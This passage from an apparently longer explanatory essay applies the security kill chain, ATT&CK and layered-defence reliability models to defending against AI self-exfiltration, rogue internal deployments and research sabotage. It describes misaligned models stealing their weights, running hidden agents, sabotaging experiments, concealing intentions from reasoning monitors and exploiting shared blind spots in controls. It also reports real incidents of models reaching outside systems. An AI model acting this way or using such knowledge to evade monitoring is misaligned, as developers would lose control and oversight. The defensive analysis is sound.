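# Dividing an AI's escape or sabotage attempt into stages that defenders can block

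## What counts as an AI escape or sabotage attempt, and what is a kill chain?

In computer security, a kill chain describes an attack as a series of stages, and the attacker is assumed to need every one. Stopping any stage would then stop the attack, so defenders use the kill chain to decide where to put their defences. Security teams developed the idea for human intruders breaking into company networks. It might also work against an AI model that copies itself out of its developer's computers, runs inside them without permission, or spoils the research it should be helping with. The fit is far from obvious, because such a model starts on the inside, with the access its job requires.

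An AI model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the model behaves usefully. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable hardware can run the model, so an escaping model would have to copy its weights elsewhere. An agent is a model with tools that let it run commands and edit files. It works through a long task without a person approving each step.

Agents already have considerable access. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview, which in April was the most capable model the company had built. Anthropic's staff used it for research, model training and security work, often as an autonomous agent. It had no permission to manage access controls, but it still had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that worried the company. Anthropic conceded that limiting the model's access could not by itself rule out any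 of them.

A misaligned model pursues aims its developer or operator did not intend. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) use much the same definition in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a policy memo from the safety lab Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network. They argue that government agencies should treat such a model like a disloyal or careless employee who has authorised access and may do damage with it.

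### Three kinds of attempt

Self-exfiltration means a model copying its own weights to computers its developer does not control. In the version Anthropic describes, the model would then set itself up to run on an outside server and pay for or steal more computing power. A capable model would then be running with no safeguards and nobody monitoring it. Even if the copy achieved nothing on its own, criminals could steal the weights from the outside server, which may be easier to break into than the developer's. In April 2026, Anthropic nonetheless judged the stakes fairly limited for Mythos Preview, and lower than for most of the other routes to harm it considered, even if the model managed to keep itself running. That judgement covered only one model, and stronger ones have followed.

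A rogue internal deployment is one or more AI agents running inside the developer's own systems without human knowledge or permission. Nothing has to leave those systems, and the agents might have a complete copy of the model on its own chips or only specially privileged access to a copy that is already running. Anthropic reserves the term for deployments that persist, and classifies those lasting less than a few days separately. Unmonitored agents could use the developer's machines to do further damage, such as stealing weights or tampering with the monitoring system.

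Research sabotage is when a model deliberately spoils the research, code or data it was asked to work on. It can be diffuse, where the model repeatedly does slightly worse work than it could, such as by writing buggy code, wasting time or pursuing unpromising ideas. It can also be targeted, where the model takes a few well-chosen actions, such as tampering with an important experiment to reverse its result. A developer may then trust a safety measure that does not work and release a dangerous model as a result.

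Developers call routes like these "pathways" in their risk reports. Anthropic listed six in April and eight in its August report, and both lists include all three kinds of attempt. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* sets out the eight.

The definitions of an escape or sabotage attempt don't require that the AI want to be free. Anthropic thought a model would be most likely to attempt self-exfiltration as an extreme workaround, when it was stuck on a long, difficult task and an outside copy of itself would be useful. A rogue internal deployment could also begin as a way around a permission or a usage limit. Anthropic's threat model covers misaligned actions whether or not the model intends to raise the risk, but it excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. Pistillo and colleagues use a broader definition, because the US government's definition of insider risk includes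 harm that an insider causes unwittingly.

This disagreement matters little for self-exfiltration, because a barrier that keeps weights from leaving works equally well whether the model is scheming, reckless or confused. It matters a great deal for research sabotage, because a bug counts as sabotage only if the model put it there on purpose.

Some real cases fall outside all three definitions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the tests and they were on the open internet. Such access is serious, but it is not self-exfiltration unless the model's weights are moved to the other system too. Nor is it a rogue internal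 deployment, since the developer knew the tests were running. It is harder to settle whether the models were misaligned, because they had been told they were in a simulation.

### Controls

A control is any measure that prevents, detects or limits an attacker's action. Prevention, such as a locked door, stops the action from succeeding. Detection, such as a camera, reveals that the action is happening or has happened. Response is what people do next to limit the damage, such as sending a guard when an alarm goes off, cutting off access, repairing the fault or warning the victims.

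The four testing incidents show how much time can pass between a preventive control failing and a detective control working. The preventive control was isolation from the internet, which the misconfiguration removed. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, the logs of what its models had done. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the company found the fourth incident only in August 2026, seven months after it happened and too late to stop it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Late detection still allowed a response, which included notifying everyone affected.

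How much harm that delay does depends on the kind of attempt. Anthropic judged that it could reverse most of the harm from targeted research sabotage if it caught the sabotage reasonably quickly, and that catching even a small share of the attempts would probably be enough, because staff would then look for the rest. It was more concerned about rogue internal deployments, where one successful launch could have serious consequences. Stolen weights are worse still, since the developer cannot recall a copy on someone else's machine. Knowing that a stage "has a control" is therefore not enough, because a log that someone reads days later may be a good control against a bad experiment but nearly useless against a theft that takes an hour.

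### The kill chain and ATT&CK

The term "kill chain" comes from the armed forces. American targeting doctrine divides an attack into six steps: find a suitable enemy target, fix its location, track it, target it by choosing a weapon, engage it, and assess the result. Planners called it a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process, and the US Air Force used it to look for gaps in its own surveillance. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin applied the idea to network intrusions, which they divided into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the intruder's final objective. They wrote that "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary", so a network's defenders can look for a stage at which to break the intruder's chain, whereas the military tries to keep its own intact.

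This is a strong claim, and it depends entirely on the assumption that the intruder needs every stage.

ATT&CK, the other standard way of dividing up an attack, makes no such assumption. It is a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, began in 2013. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* define the catalogue's terms. A tactic is the attacker's reason for an action, such as getting passwords. A technique is the means, such as extracting passwords that the operating system has stored. Many techniques have sub-techniques, which are narrower versions. A procedure is a specific real-world instance, such as a particular hacking group extracting passwords from a victim's computer with a particular tool.

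ATT&CK is a table with a column for each tactic and the techniques listed underneath. A technique can appear in several columns, because attackers may use it for different purposes. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, describe tactics as "tags" for this reason. Each technique also has an entry for ways to prevent it and another for ways to detect it, though for some techniques the entry is that no such way exists.

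The first public version, in 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. By October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the catalogue for company networks had 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. In April 2026, according to that month's *Updates* (2026), MITRE split the tactic of evading defences in two, so that hiding from a security system and breaking it now count as separate aims. These are sensible editorial decisions about how to sort behaviour, and they don't show the order in which attacks happen.

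An ordinary break-in to an office network shows the difference between the kill chain and ATT&CK. An employee opens a booby-trapped attachment, and the intruder gains remote control of that one computer. The intruder looks around the network, steals a password, moves to a file server, looks around again, steals a better password and copies out the customer records. The kill chain treats this as a single sequence, with the attachment near the beginning and everything after the intruder gains remote control in the last stage. ATT&CK has a separate tactic for almost every move. In MITRE's current list, the attachment is Initial Access, followed by Discovery, Credential Access and Lateral Movement, then Discovery and Credential Access again, and finally Collection and Exfiltration.

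A defender who reads this story as a kill chain learns that blocking the attachment would have stopped the rest of the intrusion. Using ATT&CK, the same defender notices that the intruder stole passwords twice, so a control on password theft would have had two chances to work. MITRE calls the two schemes complementary, but states that the kill chain's phases come in order, while ATT&CK's tactics have no set order and may not all appear in a single intrusion.

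Neither scheme transfers directly to a misaligned model. Hutchins and colleagues describe an intruder who has to breach a trusted boundary and establish a presence behind it. An AI agent working inside its developer already has that presence, so it can skip most of the kill chain, and most of what it might do would fall into the crowded final stage. This kind of analysis may still work for insiders, since Hutchins and colleagues cite two earlier attempts to match defences to the phases of an insider's crime, but somebody has to define new stages. ATT&CK is difficult to apply because MITRE builds it mainly from public reports of what attackers have done, and misaligned models have not yet left a record of anything like that size.

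### What a useful division has to do

Dividing an AI's escape or sabotage attempt into stages could tell defenders where to put their controls, even if putting a control at every stage would not make them safer. For example, a good map of the stages might show that defenders should spend nearly all their money on one of them.

In *SoK*, a survey of research on ATT&CK, Roy, Panaousis and colleagues (2023) found wide adoption in industry and several attempts to combine ATT&CK with the kill chain. But they found a lack of studies testing how well ATT&CK supports intrusion detection in real settings.

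Dividing an attack into stages is useful only if the stages are steps the attacker needs. If the attacker can get around a step, blocking it may only delay them. The best steps to block are unavoidable steps, which are actions that every known route to a given harm must include. Self-exfiltration seems to have one almost by definition, since the weights have to leave the system that holds them. Diffuse research sabotage has no obvious equivalent, because a model can do bad work in any task and no single piece of bad work is essential to the plan.

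The defender must also be able to record the steps and recognise them as part of an attempt. Strom and colleagues give the example of a command that displays a computer's network settings. Intruders run it to learn about the system, but technicians also run it routinely to fix faulty connections, so an alarm on every use would be worthless. Research sabotage is even harder to recognise. Anthropic accepted that low-level sabotage may look like innocent error, and that a model might carry it out without writing down any reasoning that would reveal it.

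Finally, the controls must not all fail together. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several controls at once, and a diagram that shows a defence at every stage can hide this risk. In its case on Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic relied partly on the expectation that the model would reveal its intentions in its written reasoning, both for self-exfiltration and for diffuse sabotage. It also reported that Mythos Preview seemed better than earlier models at keeping things out of that reasoning. A model that became good enough at this would weaken every monitor that reads the reasoning, at any stage. It would not weaken controls that don't depend on the reasoning, such as an employee noticing that expensive chips are running a job nobody ordered.

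## How did the original kill chain match defences to stages?

Hutchins and colleagues published the kill chain in 2011 to counter what the industry called the "advanced persistent threat", a trained, well-funded group that spends years trying to steal secrets and comes back after every failure. Antivirus software and regular patching (installing repairs for known flaws) had greatly reduced the danger from self-spreading viruses. But these defences did little against attackers who wrote their own malicious software and used "zero-day" exploits, which attack flaws that nobody has yet disclosed.

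Hutchins and colleagues objected that standard incident response began only after an intruder had broken in and assumed that the break-in came from a fixable flaw. One work they cited was the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, which Scarfone, Grance and Masone (2008) wrote for NIST, the American standards agency. The guide's phases run from preparation through detection and containment to a review afterwards, and its aims include "mitigating the weaknesses that were exploited".

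The criticism is a little unfair, because the same guide tells organisations to look for "precursors", such as somebody scanning the network, and warns them not to think of detection as strictly reactive. But the guide mostly deals with one incident at a time, whereas Hutchins and colleagues wanted to follow one attacker across many. NIST has since replaced the old cycle. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* that the cycle suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and recovery usually took a day or two.

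### The seven stages

Pietras (2015), then a Lockheed Martin vice-president, presented an invented attack on the company in *When Failure Is Not an Option*. The example shows what each stage means.

| Stage | What the attacker does | What the defender does |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Reads the company's website, downloads its annual report and notes contact details | Logs visits and studies them for patterns |
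| Weaponisation | Hides an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) in a copy of the report | Examines the file once it arrives |
| Delivery | Emails the file to an employee | Blocks the email and keeps the file for analysis |
| Exploitation | Gets the hidden code to run when the employee opens the file | Trains employees to be suspicious of attachments |
| Installation | Puts a backdoor on the computer, so as to be able to return | Stops the program from running and alerts an analyst |
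| Command and control | Has the backdoor contact an outside server, to receive orders | Blocks the connection to a known malicious address |
| Actions on objectives | Steals passwords, moves to other computers, and copies, alters or destroys data | Confirms the intrusion from the logs and starts the response plan |

From exploitation onwards, the defences in each row are meant for cases where the earlier controls have failed. Weaponisation differs from the other stages because it happens on the attacker's own computers, where a defender can't interrupt it and can only learn to recognise its results.

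Cloppert had described an earlier version in a 2009 blog post, SANS's *Security Intelligence*, written for a security training company. It had six stages, and he warned that some could happen in parallel or change places. The 2011 paper is stricter: the intruder must get through each of the first six stages before starting on the seventh. Whether real attackers do so is a matter for *Do real attacks pass through the stages in order?*

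### Three kinds of indicator

To block a stage, a defender has to recognise it. Hutchins and colleagues use the term "indicator" for any information that objectively describes an intrusion, and they distinguish three kinds. An atomic indicator, such as an email address or IP address, loses its meaning if broken down further. A computed indicator is derived from the data, such as a hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. A behavioural indicator combines several of the others to describe how the intruder works. For instance, an intruder might always start with a backdoor that contacts a certain address at a certain rate, then later replace that backdoor with a different one.

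Attackers can change some indicators much more easily than others. *What Do You Get When You Cross a Pyramid With A Chain?* (2013), a blog post by a security practitioner, combines the kill chain with a ranking of indicators called the "pyramid of pain". Hashes are at the bottom, because the smallest change to a file gives it a completely different hash. Internet addresses are nearly as easy to replace. Replacing a tool takes longer, because the attacker has to find or write another and learn to use it, and changing a whole way of working is hardest. A list of bad addresses may therefore become useless within a day.

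### The matrix of stages and responses

Hutchins and colleagues then drew up a table with the seven stages down the side and six possible responses, taken from American military doctrine, across the top. A defender can detect the attacker's action, deny it (make it impossible), disrupt it while it is under way, degrade it (make it slower or less effective), deceive the attacker, or destroy something the attacker relies on.

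The row for exploitation has three entries. Monitoring software on the employee's computer can detect the exploit. A patch denies it by removing the flaw. Data execution prevention, which stops a computer from running code in memory meant only for data, can disrupt the exploit after it starts. The cells for degrade, deceive and destroy are blank.

The table's blank cells show defenders where they have no capability and might want to buy one. Hutchins and colleagues filled 22 of the 42 cells and left the whole destroy column empty. Every stage has some means of detection. The last stage has an audit log, a way to slow network traffic and a decoy system, but nothing under deny or disrupt. That gap didn't matter much to defenders who meant to keep intruders out, but it would be serious when defending against an AI agent, which begins its work at roughly that stage.

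The matrix lists the kinds of control that exist at each stage but doesn't show how often they work, so a filled cell may hold a poor control. Hutchins and colleagues wanted defenders to measure effectiveness by recording how their controls performed against each real attempt.

### Tracing an intrusion backwards and forwards

Suppose an analyst catches an intruder's backdoor contacting its server. According to the kill chain, the intruder must already have got through the five earlier stages. The analyst works back through them to find out how the backdoor got there, what flaw the intruder exploited, what the email looked like and whom it targeted. Removing the backdoor would end this intrusion, but the next one could arrive the same way. A team that can't reconstruct the delivery has no way to block the next one, and Hutchins and colleagues treat that inability as a reason to buy better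 logging and tools.

Hutchins and colleagues wanted analysts to study attempts that fail early just as carefully, by working forward through the stages the attacker didn't reach. They call this synthesis. If a filter blocks a malicious email, analysts take the attachment apart and work out what would have happened had somebody opened it, where most organisations would count the block as a success and move on. The file may contain a new exploit or the address of a server the attacker hasn't used before, and knowing about these might help defenders if the next email gets past the filter.

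The original kill chain paper illustrates the benefit with three attempts by one group over seven months. In December, the defenders block the delivery, examine the file and find a zero-day exploit they have no defence against. In March, the group uses the same exploit but changes its weaponisation and delivery, so the controls that worked in December no longer do. If the defenders had deleted the December email without examining it, they would have had no warning of the exploit in March. By June, they have detection and blocking at every stage from weaponisation to command and control. Each time, the defenders have at least one control in place that could stop the attempt.

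### The case study: three emails in March 2009

In the paper's real example, Lockheed's response team dealt with three malicious emails over three weeks. The team linked the emails to a single group by the features they shared.

| Feature | 3 March | 4 March | 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the email | Aerospace institute's committees | Missile defence conference | Celebrities without makeup |
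| Sender's email address | First address | Same | New |
| Internet address behind the email | First address | New | Same as 4 March |
| Exploit | Known flaw in PDF software, not yet patched | Same | Zero-day in PowerPoint |
| Method of concealing the backdoor in the file | First method | Same | Same method, new key |
| Backdoor and the server it contacts | First backdoor and server | Same | Same |

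On 4 March, the repeated features let the team block the email, and the team could add the new internet address to its defences. The group used that address again in an email on 23 March, but changed nearly everything a recipient would see and included a new exploit that neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and released a patch on 12 May, fifty days after the email, so patching could not have helped before then. The team still stopped the email at delivery because the group had reused features from its earlier attempts.

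This case is good evidence that the method can work, and it counters the assumption that every compromise has a fixable flaw behind it. But it is weak evidence of how often the method works, because Lockheed's own staff chose the case, it concerns a single group, and the paper doesn't report how many attempts the team missed over the same period. The email of 3 March also wasn't really a first attempt. All five recipients had received similar malicious emails before, so the defenders already had some idea whom to watch. The group never reached its objectives, so the case provides no evidence about controls at the final stage.

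### Does "just one mitigation" break the chain?

For a single attempt, the claim is true by definition, provided that a control blocks a stage the attacker needs. The premise is that the attacker "has to be correct every step of the way", as Chandra McMahon, then Lockheed's security chief, put it in *In-depth on Incident Response* (2011), a news item from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

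A defender does not know beforehand which control will work. In the seven-month illustration, blocking the delivery was enough in December but useless by March. Hutchins and colleagues write that "just one mitigation" can stop an attempt, but for this reason they also write that completeness makes a defence resilient. A defender who expects many attempts therefore wants controls at many stages. *When does a defence at every stage lower the risk?* uses probability to examine how much protection several imperfect controls provide together.

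An intrusion into Lockheed's own network in 2011 casts more doubt on the claim. Steve Adegbite, the company's director of cybersecurity, described it in Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013). Around May or early June, someone logged in with the valid credentials of one of Lockheed's business partners, including the token that generates login codes. "We almost missed it," he said. The security team at first took the intruder for a new person in the department. Then it noticed that the user was collecting data in stages, and that the data was unrelated to that person's work. According to Threatpost's *How the RSA Attackers Swung and Missed at Lockheed Martin*, the intruders had previously broken into RSA, which makes the tokens, and into a Lockheed supplier. The team watched them for a while, then shut them out. Adegbite said Lockheed lost no information.

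This partly supports the paper, because controls at the last stage were enough. But the intruders had done much of their preparation on other companies' networks, where Lockheed could not see it, and they came in looking like an ordinary user, so the defenders had no opportunity to act at most of the stages in the matrix. Adegbite also described a control missing from the 2011 matrix, a system that withholds data even from a properly logged-in user who has no valid reason to see it.

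Hutchins and colleagues considered it essential to move detection to earlier stages. Adegbite also told the conference audience that keeping everyone out costs too much, and that the priority should be to stop intruders from leaving with anything useful. His approach seems more useful against an attacker with legitimate access.

### What the argument from repetition needs

Hutchins and colleagues claimed that attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders, contrary to the usual view that the defender must succeed every time and the attacker only once. Their argument assumes that the attacker needs every stage, and that it will return and reuse something from an earlier attempt. The defender must also have noticed what is reused and built a control around it before the next attempt. Each failure then makes the next attempt harder, because the attacker has to replace more of its equipment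 and habits.

The paper argues that attackers reuse parts of earlier intrusions because rebuilding everything each time would cost too much. This is plausible for human attackers, and Cloppert's 2009 post makes the same point about favourite tools and limited resources. But the paper doesn't measure those costs, and its conclusion lists modelling them as future work.

Defenders also need repetition because, as Cloppert wrote in a later SANS post, *Security Intelligence Defining APT Campaigns*, analysts often can't recognise a feature as significant until they have seen it more than once. His team generally looked for three or more attempts, linked by distinctive features at several stages, before concluding that it might be facing a single campaign. He also warned that campaigns change. Some groups kept the same infrastructure for years, but others didn't, so profiles need updating.

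### An attacker that may try only once

A spy group loses very little when somebody blocks its email, and it can send another the next day, as this one did. When a misaligned model tries to exfiltrate itself, the developer might see only one serious attempt, where Cloppert's team wanted three. If the attempt succeeds, whatever staff learn afterwards comes too late to stop that theft. If it fails and staff notice, they may withdraw or retrain the model.

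The premise that attackers reuse their tools also looks doubtful for AI. Lockheed recognised the email of 23 March partly by its backdoor and the server the backdoor connected to. An AI agent working inside the company that developed it may need neither, since it can use the accounts and software it was given for its job, so there might be no suspicious file or address for defenders to put on a list. A model that can write new software in minutes also has less reason than a human team to reuse old tools.

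Behaviour is more promising. Copies of a model share the same weights, so they may well act alike in similar situations, and a developer can read the records of a great many ordinary tasks. If a model has a habit of getting around permissions, it will probably do so in small ways before it does so in a large one. Diffuse research sabotage would involve repeated acts, though they might look like mistakes. These records help only if the model misbehaves in small matters as well as large ones, because a developer could learn nothing from a model that behaved perfectly until the one occasion that counted.

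Reconstruction should transfer to AI better than the rest of the method, because it doesn't depend on the attacker coming back. It may even be easier with an AI. Lockheed's analysts had to work out from a captured file what an intruder would have done next, whereas a developer that interrupts a model could run it many times from the same point in a sealed environment and see what it does. The model might behave differently if it suspected a test, so the results would not be certain, but one blocked attempt could still yield a good deal of evidence.

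The premise that every stage is necessary holds only for steps that even an agent starting inside can't skip, such as moving the weights out. A control on that step has to work on the first attempt, so it can't rely on a list of the attacker's known habits. The 2011 intrusion is a better guide here than the 2009 emails. A mismatch between the data the account was collecting and the work its owner was supposed to be doing exposed the intruder. A defender can look for such a mismatch without having seen the attacker before, as long as someone clearly understands what the work requires.

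## When does a defence at every stage lower the risk?

Suppose an intruder has to pass five stages to steal a company's customer records, and the company has one control at each. The intruder's chance of success is

P(pass stage 1) × P(pass stage 2, having passed stage 1) × … × P(pass stage 5, having passed stages 1 to 4)

Each factor after the first is the conditional probability that an intruder who has passed all the earlier stages will also pass the next one. The formula holds for any attack that needs all five stages, but the factors are hard to determine.

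The examples in this section use invented numbers. If an intruder must pass five controls, each of which stops half of the intruders who reach it, and the controls are independent, so that passing one makes an intruder neither more nor less likely to pass the next, the chance of success is 3.1%. With only one control, it would be 50%. This is the case for a defence at every stage, but it weakens quickly when the assumptions change.

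| Situation | Calculation | Intruder's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent controls, each stopping half of attempts | 0.5⁵ | 3.1% |
| The same five, with a 10% chance of one fault that disables them all | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.031 | 12.8% |
| Ten independent attempts against the original five | 1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁰ | 27% for at least one success |
| A second route that meets only two of the controls | 0.5² | 25% |

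The figure for ten attempts assumes that the intruder can keep trying after every failure. If the company noticed half of the failed attempts and shut the intruder out for good, the chance of ever succeeding would fall from 27% to about 6%. Adding a sixth control that stopped half of attempts would lower it only to 15%. Noticing failures can therefore reduce the risk more than adding another barrier, at least against an intruder who would otherwise keep trying.

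An intruder who knows about both routes will take the second, shorter one, so a sixth control on the long route makes no difference.

### One fault that disables everything

In the second row of the table, the five controls might all depend on one server. If it crashes, none of them can stop the intruder. Adding a sixth control that depends on the same server lowers the intruder's chance of success only from 12.8% to 11.4%, and no number of such controls can bring it below 10%. An otherwise identical sixth control that doesn't depend on the server lowers it from 12.8% to 6.4%.

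Testing the controls one at a time would not reveal this. Each control now fails 55% of the time, counting times when the server is down. A tester who multiplied the five failure rates would estimate the intruder's chance of success at 5.0%, well under half the true figure.

Engineers have dealt with common-cause failures like this in backup equipment for decades. Their simplest tool, the beta-factor model, assumes that a share, β, of a component's failures disable the whole group, while the rest affect only that component. If two pumps each fail to start once in a thousand attempts, and they fail independently, both will fail together once in a million attempts. If β is 10%, both will fail about once in ten thousand attempts, a hundred times as often. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapted the model to software in digital control systems,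 where backup copies may share a fault.

Risk models for American nuclear plants mostly use more detailed versions. One is the alpha-factor model, which Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*. It estimates what share of failure events involve exactly two components, exactly three, and so on. For one kind of failure in motor-driven pumps, the share involving two pumps is about 1.1% overall, but 3.5% when the cause is environmental, such as debris or extreme heat. A higher share would be expected for environmental causes, because pumps in the same building are exposed to the same conditions.

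These estimates rest on a national database of failures, which holds 164 common-cause events for 1997–2001 but only 13 for 2017–2020. The decline is good for safety, but Ma and colleagues expect it to make future estimates harder. A company estimating β for its security controls has much less data, and an AI developer guarding against its own model has almost none.

### Do separately built defences fail separately?

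One remedy is to have different people build the controls, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Software engineers had the same hope for N-version programming, in which several teams each write their own version of a program and the system uses the majority's answer.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the idea. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and told them not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, which consisted of a million more. Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time.

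But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Students at both universities made some of the same mistakes. For instance, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working independently make mistakes in the same places.

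Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of the method, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had used a "casual programming process" and too little testing, and said their own studies had produced different results. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that they could find no test of independence in those studies. Meanwhile, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics had run such a test on 20 programs from four universities, and had also found that failures were not independent. Knight and Leveson seem to have been right, at least, that independence can't be taken for granted.

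Redundancy still helped in their tests, and they never claimed otherwise. A single program failed on average 700 times in a million tests, while a majority vote of three programs failed about 40 times. If the three programs had failed independently at the same average rate, the vote would have failed only once or twice in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have expected far fewer failures than occurred.

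AI makes it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They accepted 48 programs, written with five different agent systems in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with an expected 115. Using different languages did not help much. Of the 146 pairs of programs that were in different languages and had each failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same tests. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

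The choice of AI model seems to matter more. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared programs that twelve models had written for 224 problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved a little over 40% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model.

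Coding errors are not missed attacks, so these percentages won't carry over to security monitors. They are still a reason for caution about using one copy of a model to check another copy's work. (*Do developers' risk reports show that their layers of defence are enough?* looks at the weaknesses that AI developers' own defences share.)

Testing can't fully settle whether defences fail independently either. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that for software that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent.

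### The Swiss cheese model

The psychologist James Reason pictured layered defence as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a safeguard, the holes are its weaknesses, and an accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a page from the US government's healthcare quality agency, gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. One slice is a convention for marking left and right on scans, another is the surgeon signing the correct site when first meeting the patient, and a third is a check in the operating room.

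Safety researchers disagree about how much the Swiss cheese model explains. *Hot cheese*, an article that proposes a replacement, notes complaints that the model is too simple and static for complex systems. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, defends the model against two prominent critics, including the Leveson who worked on the software experiment, and argues that they got it wrong. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace how Reason developed the model over about ten years, with direct influence from John Wreathall. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of their review, also titled *Good and bad reasons* (2020), they conclude that the model remains relevant but encourage researchers to keep looking for alternatives.

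The main problem with applying the Swiss cheese model to security is how it treats the holes, which are the weaknesses in each defence. Improvement Cymru's *Reasons Swiss Cheese Model* (2023), a guide for health workers in Wales, describes them as random in both place and size. That is a fair approximation in a hospital, where a mislabelled scan reaches a tired surgeon only by chance, although a staff shortage could weaken every defence at once. But an intruder can search for holes and wait for them to line up.

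### An attacker who chooses where to press

Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that the value of duplicating a defence depends on the threat. They are answering the common objection that anyone who can defeat one copy of a defence can defeat two. Their example is the internet's 13 root name servers, the machines at the top of its address system, which can do their job as long as one keeps working. Fires and floods are very unlikely to hit all 13 sites at once. An attacker who must guess a separate password for each server has 13 times the work. But if all the servers share a software flaw, attacking 13 is hardly more work than attacking one, however far apart they are.

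Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for two intrusion detectors, A and B, that watch the same network. If Q_A and Q_B are the average chances that each misses an attack, then

P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two detectors tend to miss the same attacks. It is zero if their misses are independent, positive if they share blind spots, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

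Suppose half of all attacks are noisy and half are quiet. Detector A misses 10% of the noisy attacks and 90% of the quiet ones, so it misses 50% on average. If detector B has the same miss rates, the product of the two averages is 25% and the covariance adds 16 percentage points, so both detectors miss 41% of attacks. If B instead misses 90% of the noisy attacks and 10% of the quiet ones, the covariance subtracts 16 points and both miss only 9%. B's average is 50% in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which pair is better.

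The difference is greater when the attacker chooses the kind of attack. An attacker who uses only quiet attacks gets past both detectors in the matching pair 81% of the time, while either kind of attack gets past both detectors in the complementary pair 9% of the time. An average is a reasonable summary for random faults because nobody chooses their mixture, but attackers control the mixture of attacks. This is one reason Littlewood and Strigini want detectors tested separately on each type of attack.

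They distinguish three ways of making defences differ. The weakest is separation, where designers only keep the defences apart, for example by using teams that don't talk to each other. Separation achieves independence at best. Forced diversity also makes the teams use different methods. With tailored diversity, the designer makes each layer strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others, as in the complementary pair. This can do better than independence, but the designer has to know the main types of attack beforehand, and a new type might get past both detectors.

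An attacker also needs knowledge to choose the best route. In the first example, an intruder who knows which route has two controls and which has five succeeds 25% of the time, while one who can't tell them apart and picks at random succeeds 14% of the time. An outsider may have to learn this by trial and error, risking discovery with each attempt. An AI agent that works on its developer's systems every day could learn much of it from that work.

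Littlewood and Strigini argue that probabilities make sense even for deliberate attacks, despite some people's doubts, because the defender is uncertain about what the attacker will do and when, even if the attacker isn't. They expect a calculation to force people to state their assumptions, but not to give a precise forecast. In a letter to a reliability journal about a model that assumed independence, Littlewood wrote that results based on wrong assumptions "have no value". By that standard, the 3.1% in the first table has no value as a forecast for any real network. It is the result a defender would get if the controls were independent and the intruder had no way round them.

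### The race between detection and response

An alarm helps only if somebody acts on it before the intruder finishes, and people who guard physical sites have long calculated the odds of that. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, presented a method from Sandia Laboratories that could run on a programmable pocket calculator. It estimates the probability that guards will interrupt an intruder in time. *EASI Model*, an appendix to a textbook on physical protection, sets out the version for a single sensor:

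P(interruption) = P(detection) × P(the alarm reaches the guards) × P(the guards respond in time, given the alarm)

If a sensor detects 90% of intruders, 95% of its alarms reach the guards, and the guards arrive in time for 60% of the alarms they receive, the system interrupts only 51% of intruders.

The same reasoning applies to a network. Suppose an intruder who is already inside spends four hours exploring, an hour stealing a password, half an hour reaching the file server and half an hour copying the records. Each stage has a detector with a 50% chance of sounding an alarm when the stage begins. Staff need 90 minutes to read an alarm, confirm it and cut off the account.

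| Alarm sounds as the intruder starts to | Time left before the theft is complete | Time left if the intruder works ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Explore the network | 6 hours | 36 minutes |
| Steal a password | 2 hours | 12 minutes |
| Move to the file server | 1 hour | 6 minutes |
| Copy the records | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |

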